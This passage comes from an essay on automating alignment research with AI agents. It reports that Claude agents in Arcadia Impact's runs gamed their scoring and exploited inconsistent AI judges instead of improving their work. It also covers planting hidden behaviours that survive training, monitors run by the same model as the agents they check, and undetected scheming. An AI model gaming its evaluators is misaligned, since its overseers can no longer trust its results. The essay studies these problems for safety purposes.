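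### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The research group Arcadia Impact examined the logs of three of its own automated alignment runs. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings. Each finding receives a score, and a leaderboard ranks them.

The first task was to teach a model sets of artificial concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought all the agents had done valuable work. A closer look at the logs showed that some had spent part of their time exploiting weaknesses in the scoring.

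In the second run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. They did so well on the official test from the start that they had no room to improve their score. So they designed harder tests, used these to refine their methods, and ended with a correct and useful result. The researchers consider this by far the most successful of the three runs.

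The third task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers have been adopting Claude's opinions through using it. AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents gained more from the judges' inconsistency than from better evidence. The researchers told the agents to try something new and adjusted the scoring, without lasting success. They also supplied a version that a human researcher had been writing separately, hoping the agents would build on it. The agents submitted it, saw that it didn't score well and returned to their earlier approach.

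Starting from the human draft made no difference because the evaluator still determined the outcome, so a better draft could help only if the judges preferred it. In the second run, the agents made a better evaluator themselves. The goal probably made this easier, because a hidden behaviour either survives further training or doesn't, and it is fairly easy to tell whether a new test is harder than the old one. The blog post had no comparable standard. The researchers also note that they had fixed the post's conclusion in advance, which may have suggested to the agents that honest work wasn't the point.

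The researchers repeated the second and third runs, and the new agents behaved much like the old ones. In the second task, they again noticed that the score was useless, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies. For the third task, the researchers changed the model, the number of agents and the time limit, and the agents exploited the judges again. In both versions of the third run, the agents also chose the same unusual statistic as their main evidence, though nobody had suggested it. It was the share of the changes to a particular evaluation toolkit that were written by Claude.

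This is direct but limited support for the claim that agents' errors will be correlated. If a company ran a second team of agents to check the first, the two teams might well agree even when both were wrong. But there were only two reruns, and all the agents were Claude models. A rerun with another company's model would show how much of the agreement is specific to Claude.

### A known failure with a good benchmark

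Whether people should hand over a piece of alignment research depends on which seeds it still needs from them. For known failures such as sycophancy, people no longer seem to need to supply the research direction, since human ideas made no clear difference in the August experiments. Seed dependence in general doesn't show that agents can't do this work.

People still have to supply the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered, and kept only the benchmarks that passed this and other checks. They then protected their results by using several benchmarks per failure, a held-out test and a separate audit.

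If the benchmarks are wrong, the agents will efficiently train the wrong behaviour. Suppose an honesty benchmark gives full marks to any confident answer. The agents would produce a model that always sounds confident, and its score would go up. A held-out benchmark would catch this only if its makers hadn't made the same mistake.

The August study's checks were also less independent than they look. Claude Opus 4.8 ran both the research agents and the monitor that approved their code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the initial literature survey, invented the audit scenarios and judged the results. If Claude models share a wrong idea of what deception looks like, these checks probably wouldn't reveal it. Nobody has shown that they do. To test this, another company's model and a few people could re-judge a sample of the audits, which wouldn't cost much.

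Anthropic's plan fits this case well. Agents can do the searching while people work on the benchmarks, and a mistake in a small experimental model does no harm. A mistake in a model with many users would matter more, so people should check the benchmarks most carefully before using a method on such a model.

### A question without a trusted score

No accepted benchmark can show whether a very capable model is scheming, or whether a model trained to be honest has only learned to recognise honesty tests. For these questions, people have to supply the formulation and the evaluator by deciding what would count as evidence. If they decide wrongly, they may get a reassuring overall safety assessment and deploy the model. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this case.

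Agents may need a research direction here too, since those Kirgis and colleagues tested coped badly when their first ideas failed. Newer models may do better.

Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision will eventually let people train agents for such questions, with human judgement as the weak teacher. This works only if the student can tell when its teacher is wrong. One of the April agents' methods, EM Posterior, corrects a label when the student's own opinion points the other way. Suppose instead that the student and the teacher make the same mistake. The student gives the worse of two replies a 70 per cent chance of being better, and the teacher picks it too. If the teacher picks a reply like this 60 per cent of the time when it is better and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't, the method calculates

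(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.78,

so it becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

In the April experiments, researchers had the correct labels, so they could measure how well the methods worked despite errors like this. They would have no such labels on a fuzzy task. A model that learned about alignment from human writing will probably share some of its teachers' misconceptions, and the method can't correct the ones they share. Good results on chat replies and maths are therefore only weak evidence that the method would work for judging alignment research.

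The same gap could appear in OpenAI's plan. AI development has many trusted scores, so a system could meet the 2028 target by excelling at research those scores can measure and still be bad at judging whether its successor is safe.

### A failure that nobody has described

Chen and colleagues list a third kind of problem among the limits of their approach. Some failures may be new in the most capable models, or so rare in weaker ones that nobody has made a benchmark for them, which leaves agents with nothing to optimise.

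Their study couldn't have found such failures. For each failure, they chose a target model only if it scored below 0.9 on every relevant safety benchmark, so that there was room to improve. This left out behaviours that a model shows only occasionally. Each audit also began with an instruction that named the failure and gave a scale for rating it. Such an audit can find new examples of a familiar failure but isn't designed to find an unfamiliar one.

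Here, the human work that automated research lacks is a concept. Without it, no test fails and no score drops, so the overall safety assessment can look excellent. A wrong concept is nearly as bad, because agents may spend months reducing something that doesn't matter.

People have supplied such concepts before. Carlsmith points out that researchers can now run experiments on ideas about deceptive AI that began as theory. Many of today's benchmarks exist because someone first described a failure in words. But people may also fail to think of the next concept, so agents don't have to be perfect at coming up with concepts to be useful.

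Handing over the other work could make this problem better or worse. Wen and colleagues want agents to take over well-specified problems so that people have more time for the vague and risky ones that most need human judgement. If that happens, people might describe new failures sooner. But a company that keeps seeing good scores could also conclude that little remains to be done, and researchers who spend their days checking agents' output won't have much time for anything else.

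### Whether AI will supply these seeds itself

Mathematics provides the best reason to think that AI will learn to supply evaluators and concepts. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show that a model can overturn beliefs it learned from a field's literature.

Agents doing alignment research have shown smaller signs of the same ability. The agents in Arcadia Impact's second run replaced a useless test with better ones, and the agents in the August study proposed less familiar methods when a filter required them to. Carlsmith adds that conceptual research might be easier to automate than laboratory science in one respect, because nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish.

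The AI models in mathematics, however, overturned answers to questions that people had already stated precisely. They could also convince doubters, because anyone with the right training, or a proof checker, could verify the argument. Suppose that a model concluded that the field's honesty tests measure the wrong thing. It could not prove this, and reviewers who trusted the tests might mark its conclusion as an error. If the company trained the model on those reviews, the model would become less likely to raise the point again. Agents could inherit the field's blind spots in this way even if they were able to recognize them.

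Automated research also has the fewest recorded successes in changing the question. On the uncertainty inequality, for example, people rather than AI found the better formulations.

Inherited assumptions have caused serious failures in other fields. Before 2008, financial analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations they had estimated while house prices were only rising. Their models worked under those conditions and failed together when prices fell. More careful testing on the same data probably wouldn't have helped, because the data included no fall in prices. Aircraft have also flown into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specifications required. It took researchers from outside engineering, who studied how people use machines, to point out that crews could lose track of what the automation was doing.

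In the aviation case, outsiders found the flaw, and an AI model could act as either an outsider or an insider. Its training covered human factors, finance and number theory, so it could bring in an idea that alignment researchers don't have. But most of its knowledge of alignment comes from those same researchers, and it may work as they do when given an alignment task. The August agents mostly chose techniques already popular in the alignment literature. That may have been sensible, since the techniques worked, but the agents evidently don't look far outside the field unless something makes them.

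An experiment could show which of these tendencies is stronger. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses agents to look for them. They also suggest testing agents on research projects that finished after the models' training data ended. The two ideas could be combined by choosing projects in which a field later discovered that one of its benchmarks or assumptions was wrong. This would test agents on errors that a whole field had missed, rather than on errors that a team could think of planting. Agents would receive only papers from before the discovery and would assess their conclusions, along with those of some papers that have held up. The researchers would count how often the agents found the real flaw and how often they objected to sound work.
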